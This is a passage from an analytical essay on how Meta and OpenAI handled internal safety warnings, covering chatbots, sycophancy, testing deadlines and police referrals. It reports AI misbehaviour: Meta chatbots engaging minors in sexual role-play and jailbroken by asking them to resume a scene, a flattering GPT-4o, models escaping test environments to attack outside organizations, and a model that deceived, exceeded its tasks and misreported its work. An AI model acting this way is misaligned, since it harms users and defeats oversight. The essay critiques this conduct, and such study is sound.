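Stone's claim that the state cherry-picked its documents has some merit. The February message suggests that Zuckerberg accepted an important part of his safety staff's advice, but someone who read only the state's allegation would conclude that he rejected all of it.

But the state included that message in its own filing, which weakens the charge of cherry-picking. Stone also makes the message sound slightly stricter than reported. He says Zuckerberg directed that explicit chatbots shouldn't be available to "younger users", which sounds like a rule for all minors, but the reported instruction was firm only about younger teens.

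Stone's reply also doesn't address the off switch. Meta said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* that parents had "long been able to see" whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, and that it had announced further parental controls in October 2025. Neither statement contradicts the claim that Meta refused an off switch in March 2024.

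The charge of selective quotation is strongest against the meeting summary, where a few missing words could change the meaning of "less restrictive than proposed". Meta has the original and could release the rest. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that the company had opposed handing over any chatbot records, partly on the grounds that the trial was close.

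A better check is evidence that didn't come through the state's lawyers. Some of it had appeared nine months before the filing became public.

### What The Wall Street Journal found

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (April 2025) gave a longer history of the same dispute, based on accounts from people who had worked on the chatbots and on some internal documents. Meta began with strict limits on racy conversation. At the hacker conference Defcon in 2023, where contestants tried to make companies' chatbots misbehave, Meta's was much harder to provoke than its rivals, and more boring.

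Product managers afterwards told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with the team for being too cautious. Meta loosened the rules and, among other changes, exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. It did so despite staff warnings that this would give adults access to sexualized underage characters and give children access to chatbots that would act out sexual fantasies with them.

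The Journal's sources describe Zuckerberg's motive as competitive. In autumn 2024 he reportedly criticized managers for moving too slowly on humanlike chatbots and asked why they needed such strict guardrails. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said, according to employees familiar with the remarks.

Safety staff understood that Zuckerberg wouldn't give up chatbot romance altogether, so they asked only to stop characters from impersonating minors and to keep underage users away from chatbots capable of sexual role-play. He at first vetoed a proposal to limit companionship chatbots to older teenagers. Late in 2024, after a long campaign that brought in more senior executives, he agreed to bar registered teen accounts from chatbots created by other users. The Journal bases this account on employees and documents from the time. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg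 had resisted adding safeguards.

If the Journal's account is right, the veto meets the three tests better than anything in New Mexico's filing. Staff had warned about the specific harm and made a concrete proposal, which the chief executive rejected. Meta's later ban on user-created chatbots for teen accounts suggests that age restrictions were workable.

This account calls for caution because the sources are anonymous, and many of them may have been on the losing side of the argument. The Journal also doesn't say how long the veto lasted. A veto of a few weeks would look like an ordinary disagreement that the safety staff partly won, while one that lasted a year would look much worse. The concession also left a large gap, because Meta AI, the company's own assistant, could engage in sexual role-play too and remained open to everyone aged 13 and over.

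Starting in January 2025, the Journal's reporters tested that gap in hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and user-created chatbots. Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by giving an age and school grade. It often refused at first or tried to change the subject, but the reporters could regularly get around this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

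Meta's staff already knew about the problem. One employee wrote in an internal note that testers had found multiple cases where "within a few prompts, the AI will violate its rules", even if the user claimed to be 13. The note implies that Meta had a rule against this, which fits the instruction Zuckerberg reportedly gave in February 2024. So the explicit conversations with young teenagers look more like a known failure to enforce a rule than a decision to allow them. But the exemption for romantic role-play must have made the rule harder to enforce, since the chatbot had to allow a scene for one user and refuse the same scene for another.

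The evidence about underage characters is harder for Meta to explain. Zuckerberg reportedly said that adults shouldn't have romances with such characters, but fourteen months later the Journal found that Meta still allowed adults to have romances with chatbots that described themselves as high-school aged. In February 2025 the Journal's reporters sent Meta transcripts of a sexualized schoolgirl character that a user had created, and the character was still available two months later. Safety staff were frustrated, but the leaders of the generative AI product said they were comfortable with the balance between usage and propriety.

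So the instruction that Meta cites in Zuckerberg's defense either never became a rule or wasn't enforced. The documents don't show whether he found out, but somebody at Meta had the transcripts and could have deleted the character right away. Leaving it up was close to deliberate tolerance, and the product's leaders are the people most likely to be responsible.

### Whether the tests were contrived

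Meta called the Journal's testing manipulative and unrepresentative. Its spokesman said the scenario was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and spoke of people who "spend hours manipulating our products". Nusca (2025), in *Meta changes AI chatbots after report*, pointed out that the company didn't deny the chatbots' behavior.

Meta is right that such tests can't measure how often teenagers have these conversations, because reporters who set out to get bad answers will find more of them than the average user. But according to the internal note, the safeguards failed within a few prompts, so getting past them doesn't take hours. People familiar with the work also told The Wall Street Journal that companionship, often with romantic overtones, was the main use of Meta's AI characters, so a romantic conversation that turns sexual isn't a strange way to use them.

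Meta has used much the same method itself. According to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, which relays an investigation by WIRED, hundreds of contractors created dummy accounts for users under 18 to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI responded to questions about suicide, drugs and sex. The project was still running in April 2026, and none of the three rival companies knew about it. Meta called it routine safety work, which seems fair, but then it's hard to see why reporters shouldn't test Meta's chatbots the same way.

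The judge in the New Mexico case, Bryan Biedscheid, was unimpressed by a similar argument. A jury had already found against Meta on other claims. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he noted that Meta had spent considerable time at trial explaining how often adolescents get around its age checks, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that people weren't using its chatbots as intended. Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, had testified about how both adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots to create sexualized interactions.

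Biedscheid concluded that harmful use was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". He ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from simulating such interactions with a minor. His finding shows that the misuse was more than hypothetical. It doesn't establish what Zuckerberg or anyone else at Meta was thinking, because a company can negligently fail to foresee what it should have expected.

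Meta responded to the Journal before the article came out. It gave accounts registered to teenagers their own version of Meta AI, which would go no further than kissing, and sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices it had licensed. It had promised the actors that it would keep their voices out of such conversations. These changes suggest that Meta could have built the safer version earlier, had someone made it a priority. They don't prove that the problem was common, since a company may fix a rare problem because it's embarrassing.

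The fix was partial. In the days before publication, the Journal's testers found that Meta AI still often went along with romantic scenarios when a user claimed to be underage. The fix seems to have relied on the age listed in the account, which a child can falsify.

### The product Meta says it held back

A Meta report dated June 6, 2025, six weeks after the Journal's article, gave the results of the company's own chatbot tests. New Mexico presented the results during the jury trial, with testimony from its expert witness, New York University professor Damon McCoy. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported on them in February. The chatbot failed 66.8% of the tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6% of those on sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% of those on suicide and self-harm.

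These figures come from red-teaming, or hostile testing. The failure rate is the share of test attempts that got a rule-breaking answer, and it doesn't include ordinary conversations.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to get harmful answers about child exploitation and succeed 668 times, and one real conversation in 10,000 includes a similar attempt. If those attempts succeed at the same rate, 10 million real conversations would contain about 1,000 attempts and 668 harmful answers. The failure rate under testing is 66.8%, while less than 0.007% of all conversations go wrong, though that still means 668 conversations that nobody would want a child to have.

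The rate also depends on how the testers chose their prompts. Starting with prompts that had made an earlier version fail would produce a higher figure than copying what teenagers usually type. A mild violation may also count the same as a terrible one. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) adds that manual testing generally isn't meant to be statistically representative, and that more failures can simply mean the testers got better at finding them. The coalition represents technology companies, which would like people to read such figures leniently, but it's right that a failure rate means little if you don't know what the testers tried.

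People have already misread these results. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, a notice from McCoy's engineering school, describes Meta's chatbots as violating its content policies "up to 67% of the time". That figure comes from hostile tests of a product that Meta hadn't released, but most readers would take it to mean two-thirds of conversations with chatbots that people were using.

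Even so, 66.8% is a bad result. Safeguards against child exploitation are supposed to stop exactly the people who make hostile attempts, and they worked only about a third of the time. The results on suicide are also worrying, because a teenager in crisis may keep rephrasing a question without meaning to attack the system.

Meta says it never launched the product because of these tests. If so, this is the best example in the New Mexico evidence of the company heeding a warning. Its testers found a serious danger, and someone with authority chose the safest option, which was not to release it. It would be unreasonable to treat the test report as proof that Meta tolerated the harm. Doing so would also give every company a reason to test less, because plaintiffs could use the failures it found as evidence against it.

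Companies cancel products for many reasons, so a dated decision that cited the test results would make the explanation stronger. If the chatbots that Meta had already released used the same model and filters as the unreleased one, then from June 2025 Meta had reason to think they would fail similar tests. Failure rates for the released chatbots, measured with the same prompts, would show whether Meta acted on the results for those chatbots too.

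### How teenagers' access changed

Accounts differ on when Meta first suspended teenagers' access to its companion chatbots. *Court documents show Meta safety teams sent warnings about romantic AI conversations* (2026), Creative Collaboration's repost of a Mashable article, dates the pause to August 2025, after Reuters reported on the content standards. Engadget dates it to January 2026. The later date is more plausible for a complete pause, because Meta was still announcing parental controls for these chats in October 2025. In August, Meta probably made only the narrower training changes that it called interim.

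The October plan would let parents turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see what their children were discussing without reading the full conversations. Ortutay (2025) reported in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* that these controls would arrive in early 2026. But parents wouldn't be able to turn off the Meta AI assistant, which Meta said would remain available for information and education, with age-appropriate protections.

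This was less than staff had apparently asked for in March 2024, when they wanted to let parents "turn GenAI off". The exception was also strange, because Meta AI was the chatbot that had engaged in sexual role-play with the Journal's 13-year-old test accounts. Meta could reasonably reply that it had since built a safer version for teenagers and that an assistant that helps with homework is worth keeping, but parents might have wanted to make that decision themselves.

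The same week, Meta announced new limits for teenagers' Instagram accounts, which also applied to AI chats. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said the limits were partly about "forestalling legislation that Meta doesn't want to see".

In January 2026 Meta went further and removed teenagers' access to AI characters entirely until a new version with parental controls was ready. It did so about a week before the New Mexico messages became public and shortly before the jury trial began on February 2. The trial may have affected the timing, but it need not have been Meta's only reason. Meta had promised the controls in October, and a careful company would withdraw a product until its safeguards were finished.

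In July 2026 Meta said it would also alert parents if a teenager's AI chats suggested a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). In October it brought parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) described the tools as global and said they also let parents restrict what teenagers do in the app.

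Unlike most later safeguards, the parental controls had been considered at Meta before. Staff had argued for an off switch by March 2024, when the company found the idea unacceptable. Meta announced an off switch for its AI characters in October 2025 and has not explained why it changed its position.

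## When a launch date or a usage figure outweighs a warning

Meta's leaders reportedly turned down specific proposals from safety staff. A company can also override a warning that nobody argues against, because the warning is vague and the case for going ahead includes a percentage or a date. The best-documented example is the April 2025 update to ChatGPT. Some of OpenAI's testers thought something was off, but the company released the update anyway. It withdrew the update within days, after users complained that the chatbot had become absurdly flattering.

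Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The fault was probably more irritating than dangerous for most users, but it could do real harm to someone who was already unwell.

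### What OpenAI had in front of it

The update changed GPT-4o, the model that people got by default when they opened ChatGPT. OpenAI put it through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Math, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good results |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, plus questions on topics like suicide | Good enough for the update to go ahead |
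| Expert testers | How the model feels to talk to | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users liked it |

Of these, OpenAI describes only the safety tests as able to block a launch. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec told the model not to be sycophantic. Some staff were researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but OpenAI hadn't yet made that work part of its release process.

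OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users in the A/B test had responded well. A week later, it described this as "the wrong call".

The fault came from training, where engineers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the existing reward that had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

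OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The response was fast, but it also shows that OpenAI could have kept the earlier version instead of releasing the update.

### What employees told The New York Times

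That November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) published a fuller account, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers built many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Users preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH, and four employees said its users were also more likely to return every day. By then, the return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI.

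The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off, too eager to keep the conversation going and praise the user. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, according to three employees. But the reporters write that "when decision time came, performance metrics won out over vibes."

OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But the employees describe a team that had identified the problem by name. If the employees are right, the warning was much more specific than OpenAI suggested.

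Both accounts could still be true. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and a worry raised in a chat channel may never reach the person who decides on the launch. The article also doesn't give an exact date for the channel. The messages would show what the team said and who read it, but they aren't public.

OpenAI's own account doesn't mention daily return rates, although it lists "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company tracks returning users because returning is a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. People do return to products they find useful, but a return rate doesn't distinguish them from people who can't stop talking to the chatbot.

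### Why the number won

A manager can act more easily on the result of an A/B test than on testers' feeling that an update is "slightly off." The test result has a size and a margin of error, and the manager can compare it with the result of the last update. From the testers' comment alone, the manager can't tell how many people the fault might hurt, or what engineers would have to change to satisfy the testers. If the manager delays the launch because of that feeling and nothing was wrong, the company has lost weeks of improvements.

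Favoring the number over a warning can be reasonable, because expert testers must often have misgivings that come to nothing, and a company that stopped for all of them would rarely release anything. Simon Willison wrote in *2nd May 2025* (2025) that he thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers. But the deeper problem was that the A/B test couldn't have found the harm even if it had been large.

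An invented example shows why. Suppose 10,000 people try the old version of a chatbot and 10,000 try the new one.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Came back the next day | 4,000 | 4,200 |
| Had a mental health crisis | 7 | 14 |

Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 70 in the first row, so a gap of 200 is convincing evidence that the new version brings people back. In the second row, the rate of crises doubled, but a gap of seven could easily be chance with numbers this small. If the doubling is real, releasing the new version to 500 million people, the weekly audience OpenAI reported at the time, would mean 350,000 more people have a crisis.

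The starting rate in the example comes from OpenAI's later estimate, reported by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate doesn't mean ChatGPT caused those signs. The example is also generous to the company, because it assumes that somebody was counting crises. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but they weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

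Flattery makes these figures even less reliable. Someone who believes that ChatGPT understands him better than any person ever has will talk to it every day and rate its answers highly, so he counts as a satisfied customer in an A/B test. The users whom sycophancy harms most can therefore raise the figures that lead a company to release a sycophantic model.

### Going back to a version that also flattered

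Two of the three tests for deliberate tolerance are easy to apply to the release of HH. OpenAI could have kept the old version, and says it considered doing so but decided against it. It hasn't named the person who decided, though the Times reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. The third test, knowledge, is harder to apply. The company knew that some testers were uneasy, but there is little evidence that anyone expected the update to hurt people.

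OpenAI had earlier signs of harm. In 2020 the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested its technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025 chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them, and Altman asked staff to look into it. These signs make it harder for OpenAI to claim it was surprised. But knowing that emotional chatbots are risky in general is different from knowing that HH was harmful, so the release looks more like poor judgment, and perhaps negligence, than deliberate tolerance of harm.

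OpenAI's next decision is harder to excuse. It restored GG, a version from late March that was also too flattering. Altman had acknowledged this on X, writing that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because GG was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions.

OpenAI's public account was more reassuring. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* told users that they now had an earlier model "with more balanced behavior", which was true compared with HH, and that the company was testing new fixes. So OpenAI's leaders knew about the fault, had older versions available, and kept a model that still had it, which at least partly meets all three tests.

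How serious this was depends on what harm OpenAI thought the fault could do. Altman's word "annoying" suggests he saw it as a nuisance. But on May 2 OpenAI wrote that this kind of behavior could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, so after that it can't claim to have thought the behavior was merely annoying. In August it made GPT-5, a less validating model, the default. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. It didn't establish whether GG contributed to any of them.

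Adam Raine died two weeks before HH came out, so HH can't have contributed to his death. GG had been in use for roughly the last two weeks of his life.

### The break reminder

Usage figures can also make a company slow to adopt a safeguard. In 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. The chatbot's humanlike voice made no difference, though the researchers had expected it to. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

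The researchers published the study in March 2025, a month before HH. It led to the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it, and that some colleagues doubted the study because of its size and design. Nothing came of the idea until months later, when reports had emerged of how badly some users were affected.

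The study's critics were right that a correlation doesn't show whether heavy ChatGPT use makes people lonely or lonely people use ChatGPT more. That would be a good reason not to announce that ChatGPT harms its users, but it's a much weaker reason not to suggest a break after several hours. A precaution this simple doesn't need strong proof, and OpenAI could have A/B tested the reminder as easily as anything else.

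The reminder seems to have failed because its supporters didn't press for it and nobody else was responsible for it. None of the employees quoted on this said OpenAI shelved it because it would have reduced usage, and there is no report that anyone senior considered and refused it. Its failure wasn't deliberate tolerance, but it suggests that staff had learned what kind of proposal the product team would welcome, and an outsider reading the company's records would find no trace of a refusal.

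After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, based on testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good. But in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure ever. He wrote that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees, and his message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A growth target doesn't prove that anyone overruled a warning, but it makes future vague warnings harder to act on.

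### Testing against a deadline

A launch date, unlike a usage figure, shifts the burden of proof. Before the company sets a date, the people who want to release a model have to show that it's ready, but afterwards the release will happen unless somebody proves in time that it shouldn't.

OpenAI has faced this complaint since at least 2024. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*, whose title quotes someone close to the company, relayed reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing of the original GPT-4o. In June 2024, current and former employees had already warned in an open letter that the company was "recklessly" racing for dominance. The Decoder noted further reports by April 2025 that safety reviews had become significantly shorter since GPT-4.

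Shorter testing isn't always worse. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) argues that the company could now improve its models more often and therefore needed automated tests that could keep up, with "deep dives" by experts to check that those tests measured the right things. This makes sense for dangers that a company already knows how to measure. But ten days later OpenAI released HH, which had a fault that the automated tests missed and some of the human testers noticed.

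The most serious charge about deadlines appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times report from September 2026. According to the report, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models got out of their test environments and attacked outside organizations.

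This case is stronger than that of the April update because the warning was in writing, concerned a particular weakness, and reached people with the authority to act. The executives' reply matters most because, as reported, they responded to a safety concern by citing the schedule. If they had written that they had looked at the monitoring and thought it was adequate, this would be a disagreement between experts. Someone who knows of a serious risk and goes ahead because of a deadline is close to conscious disregard.

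Caution is still warranted because the Times viewed the messages, but the report only briefly paraphrases them. It doesn't say what additional monitoring the two employees wanted, how much delay it would have caused, or whether the executives looked into the matter separately. The emails may also seem more convincing in hindsight than they did at the time, because a large company receives many warnings and journalists look for the ones that came true.

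OpenAI disputes that it ignores its staff. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said it takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the Times article. He acknowledged that OpenAI needs to improve its safety work faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. His reply, as summarized, doesn't address the two emails. According to the summary, president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey made most day-to-day security decisions, and Altman wasn't deeply involved. The summary also reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents, so a rushed schedule at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation.

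The two employees weren't the first to complain. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some of them came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. That was an impression, and their main fear was that outsiders could steal the company's secrets, not that a model would behave badly. Still, their impression matches what the two employees later said they heard from executives.

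### Competition as a stated reason

Companies rarely admit that they went ahead because of a deadline, but they openly cite competition, and two have written it into their safety policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Harm from a flattering chatbot falls far outside that definition. For dangers on that scale, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders decide whether to accept them, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

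One clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a highly capable system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that safeguards do less good when the danger is available elsewhere. If a competitor's unguarded model will already help anyone design a particular weapon, refusing the same request in ChatGPT mostly inconveniences chemists with legitimate questions. Critics attacked the clause when it appeared, as Fortune (2025) reported. One problem is that several companies could follow the same logic. OpenAI could lower its safeguards to just above those of the most careless developer, a third company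 could lower its own to just above OpenAI's, and soon the most careless developer would set the standard for everyone. The conditions slow this process but don't prevent it, and OpenAI decides whether they have been met. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason as "a collective action problem". The policy argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its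 ability to do safety research, which might leave the world less safe.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. The company had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, because the science of testing wasn't good enough. Governments had moved slowly and had become more interested in growth and competitiveness. And one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards needed for future models alone. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

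These arguments have some force, but critics can fairly reply that Anthropic must have known in 2023 that it would have competitors, and that a promise to pause matters only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic has replaced the promise with a published roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

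Neither policy by itself is evidence of deliberate tolerance. Both companies published their reasons, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it wasn't setting aside a particular warning. But the policies may considerably weaken future warnings. An employee with a bad enough test result could have pointed to a firm promise to pause. Now the employee has to persuade people who have already said publicly that falling behind is dangerous too, and who may have a launch date to meet.

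### The model OpenAI didn't release

A warning sometimes outweighs a launch date. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on September 28 that it had dropped the plan, hours after The Wall Street Journal broke the news. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

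This decision was expensive. OpenAI had already described Astra as the state of the art in software engineering, science and several other fields. The release was only weeks away, and the company's rivals hadn't stopped. Why did this warning prevail when others hadn't?

The warning about Astra probably carried more weight because it consisted of figures that could be compared with the previous model's, rather than a feeling. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Astra did worse than that model in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorized task and the other on reporting what it had done. The chatbot that Meta says it held back in 2025 had also failed tests with numerical results.

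But measuring a problem isn't enough if the company has decided in advance that the result can't block a launch. In May 2025 OpenAI said it used its deception tests mostly to track progress, not to block launches. By September 2026 poor results on deception could stop the release of its most advanced model, and the head of safety systems explained the decision. This is the sort of change OpenAI had promised after the update that flattered users, and it deserves some credit for making it.

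The timing also suggests a less flattering, commercial motive. OpenAI's models had recently attacked outside organizations, and a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is the kind that might do so again. Releasing it would have been commercially reckless, regardless of safety concerns. The company had also started to accept delays for this reason. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described a pause in its advanced training that August and additional monitoring that would increase computing costs during development by 20%. OpenAI hasn't published its internal discussions, so we can't tell how much the test results and the fear of another incident each influenced the decision.

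OpenAI could keep offering Astra's predecessor, but it could also have kept the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025, so having a fallback doesn't explain the difference.

OpenAI has since tried to make such decisions less dependent on circumstances. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it confirmed the shelving, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The company said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

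These reviews require the people who want to proceed to make the case, whereas a launch date puts that burden on the people who want to wait. But the reviews are OpenAI's own rules, which it can change, and the company has argued that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The Astra decision also doesn't test the promise that OpenAI made after its flattering update, because Astra failed measurable tests. Outsiders still don't know what OpenAI would do with a model that passed every test but "felt" slightly off.

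## When a danger is seen but falls below the threshold for action

Before a launch, senior people can spend weeks on a warning about one model. Once the model is in use, most warnings concern individual users, and there are too many for executives to consider each one. Companies therefore decide in advance how serious a case must be before staff act on it. One such rule is the referral threshold, which sets how serious a flagged conversation must be before the company tells the police. Under such a rule, employees can notice a danger, describe it correctly and take it no further without disobeying any instruction.

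In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence, but didn't tell the police. On February 10, 2026, she became the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The authorities say the 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students, a teacher and herself at a school (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

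### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI described its process in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), two months after the shooting. Some details may have differed in June 2025, but the main steps fit what is known about the case.

| Step | Question | What happened in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic detection | Does a person need to look at this? | Software flagged the account |
| Human review | Did the user break the rules, or might they be violent? | Staff read the conversations |
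| Ban | Should the user lose the account? | OpenAI banned it |
| Deeper investigation | How serious is the danger outside the chat? | About a dozen employees discussed it |
| Police referral | Is the risk imminent and credible? | OpenAI decided that it wasn't |

The detection software includes classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. The software can't reliably tell a plan from a short story, so trained reviewers read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the case, treat it as a violation, or escalate it for deeper investigation, which OpenAI reserves for a "limited subset of cases".

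A police report needs a different threshold from a ban because a mistaken report can do more harm. A user banned by mistake loses an account and can appeal, but one reported by mistake may find officers at the door, which an appeal can't undo. OpenAI therefore doesn't tell the police about most of its bans for violence. Its "zero-tolerance policy" for using its tools to assist violence covers who may use ChatGPT, not when to call the police.

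A ban also has a safety drawback, because the company can no longer watch what the person does with that account. The Tumbler Ridge suspect opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it didn't know about this account until after the shooting, although its process includes trying to stop banned users from returning.

### What staff saw and what they urged

The Wall Street Journal first reported the case in February 2026. According to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, the user described gun violence scenarios over several days. Some of the OpenAI employees who discussed her posts saw them as signs of possible real violence and urged senior management to contact the Canadian police.

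OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the activity hadn't met the company's bar, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes a company statement that instead refers to a "credible or imminent plan". If either condition is enough, OpenAI should report a believable threat with no date attached, but not if the test requires both. OpenAI's later documents use "imminent and credible", so staff were probably applying the stricter version.

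The decision may well have depended on the word "imminent". The shooting came eight months after the ban, and nothing made public shows that the user was already planning it in June. Staff could have applied the rule correctly and still reached a terrible result, in which case the rule was at fault. Requiring imminence excludes people in the early stages of planning, when the police would have the most time to intervene. It also excludes many more people who write violent things and never act on them, which is presumably why OpenAI wanted the requirement.

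The company also cites privacy. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told NPR that staff try to identify warning signs of violence while protecting users' privacy. People tell ChatGPT things they wouldn't tell a friend, and some would stop if they thought the police might read them. This is a good argument for a high threshold in general, but a weaker one for not reporting an account that employees had already read and singled out as possibly dangerous.

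OpenAI also had only some of the relevant information. The Decoder notes that the suspect had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. OpenAI's staff couldn't be expected to know that, but the police could have asked other companies and people who knew her. A referral can be worthwhile even if the company isn't sure, because the police can combine it with other information.

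### Who made the decision

Accounts differ on who made the decision. Fortune (2026), also relying on the Journal, wrote that the dozen employees debated the matter and "ultimately decided not to" alert the authorities. In The Decoder's summary, some of them wanted a referral and management declined. Fortune's version describes an argument among employees that the cautious side lost. The Decoder's is much closer to deliberate tolerance, because in it people with authority heard a specific warning and rejected it.

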